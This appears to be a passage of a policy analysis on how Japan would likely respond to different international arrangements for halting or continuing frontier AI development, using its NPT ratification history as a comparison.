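If the United States and China stopped developing frontier AI and asked every other country to stop too, Japan would probably join. It would not fall behind other countries, its chips would become more useful as methods improved, and refusing would put it at odds with the United States, which protects it. It would bargain hard over where the limit was set, how industrial secrets were protected and what research was allowed, and it would want a withdrawal clause. The danger is that Japan would take too long to join. It ratified the NPT more than six years after signing it, and an AI agreement might not survive if a major chip supplier stayed undecided for that long.

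**A moving frontier with guaranteed access.** If American companies kept building frontier AI and Japan were asked to abstain in return for access to their models, Japan would probably accept in practice but decline to put it in a treaty. It would buy American models, fund Noetra and say that it had ruled nothing out, which is roughly what it does now. A formal renunciation seems possible only if the American government publicly guaranteed access itself and backed the guarantee with something Japan could hold, such as model weights stored in the country. Miki needed Ford's public assurance before he could get the NPT past his own party, even though most Japanese did not want nuclear weapons.

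**A moving frontier without access.** Japan would almost certainly refuse to forgo frontier AI. If it added no chips, its capacity relative to the frontier would halve about every five months, so a promise to wait would soon mean giving up on ever competing. Refusing would not put Japan at the frontier, because a US government that withheld models might well withhold chips too. Japan would more likely pool money and machines with France and Germany, rely on open-weight models in the meantime, including Chinese ones, and use its chemicals and chipmaking equipment to bargain for a return to the second case.
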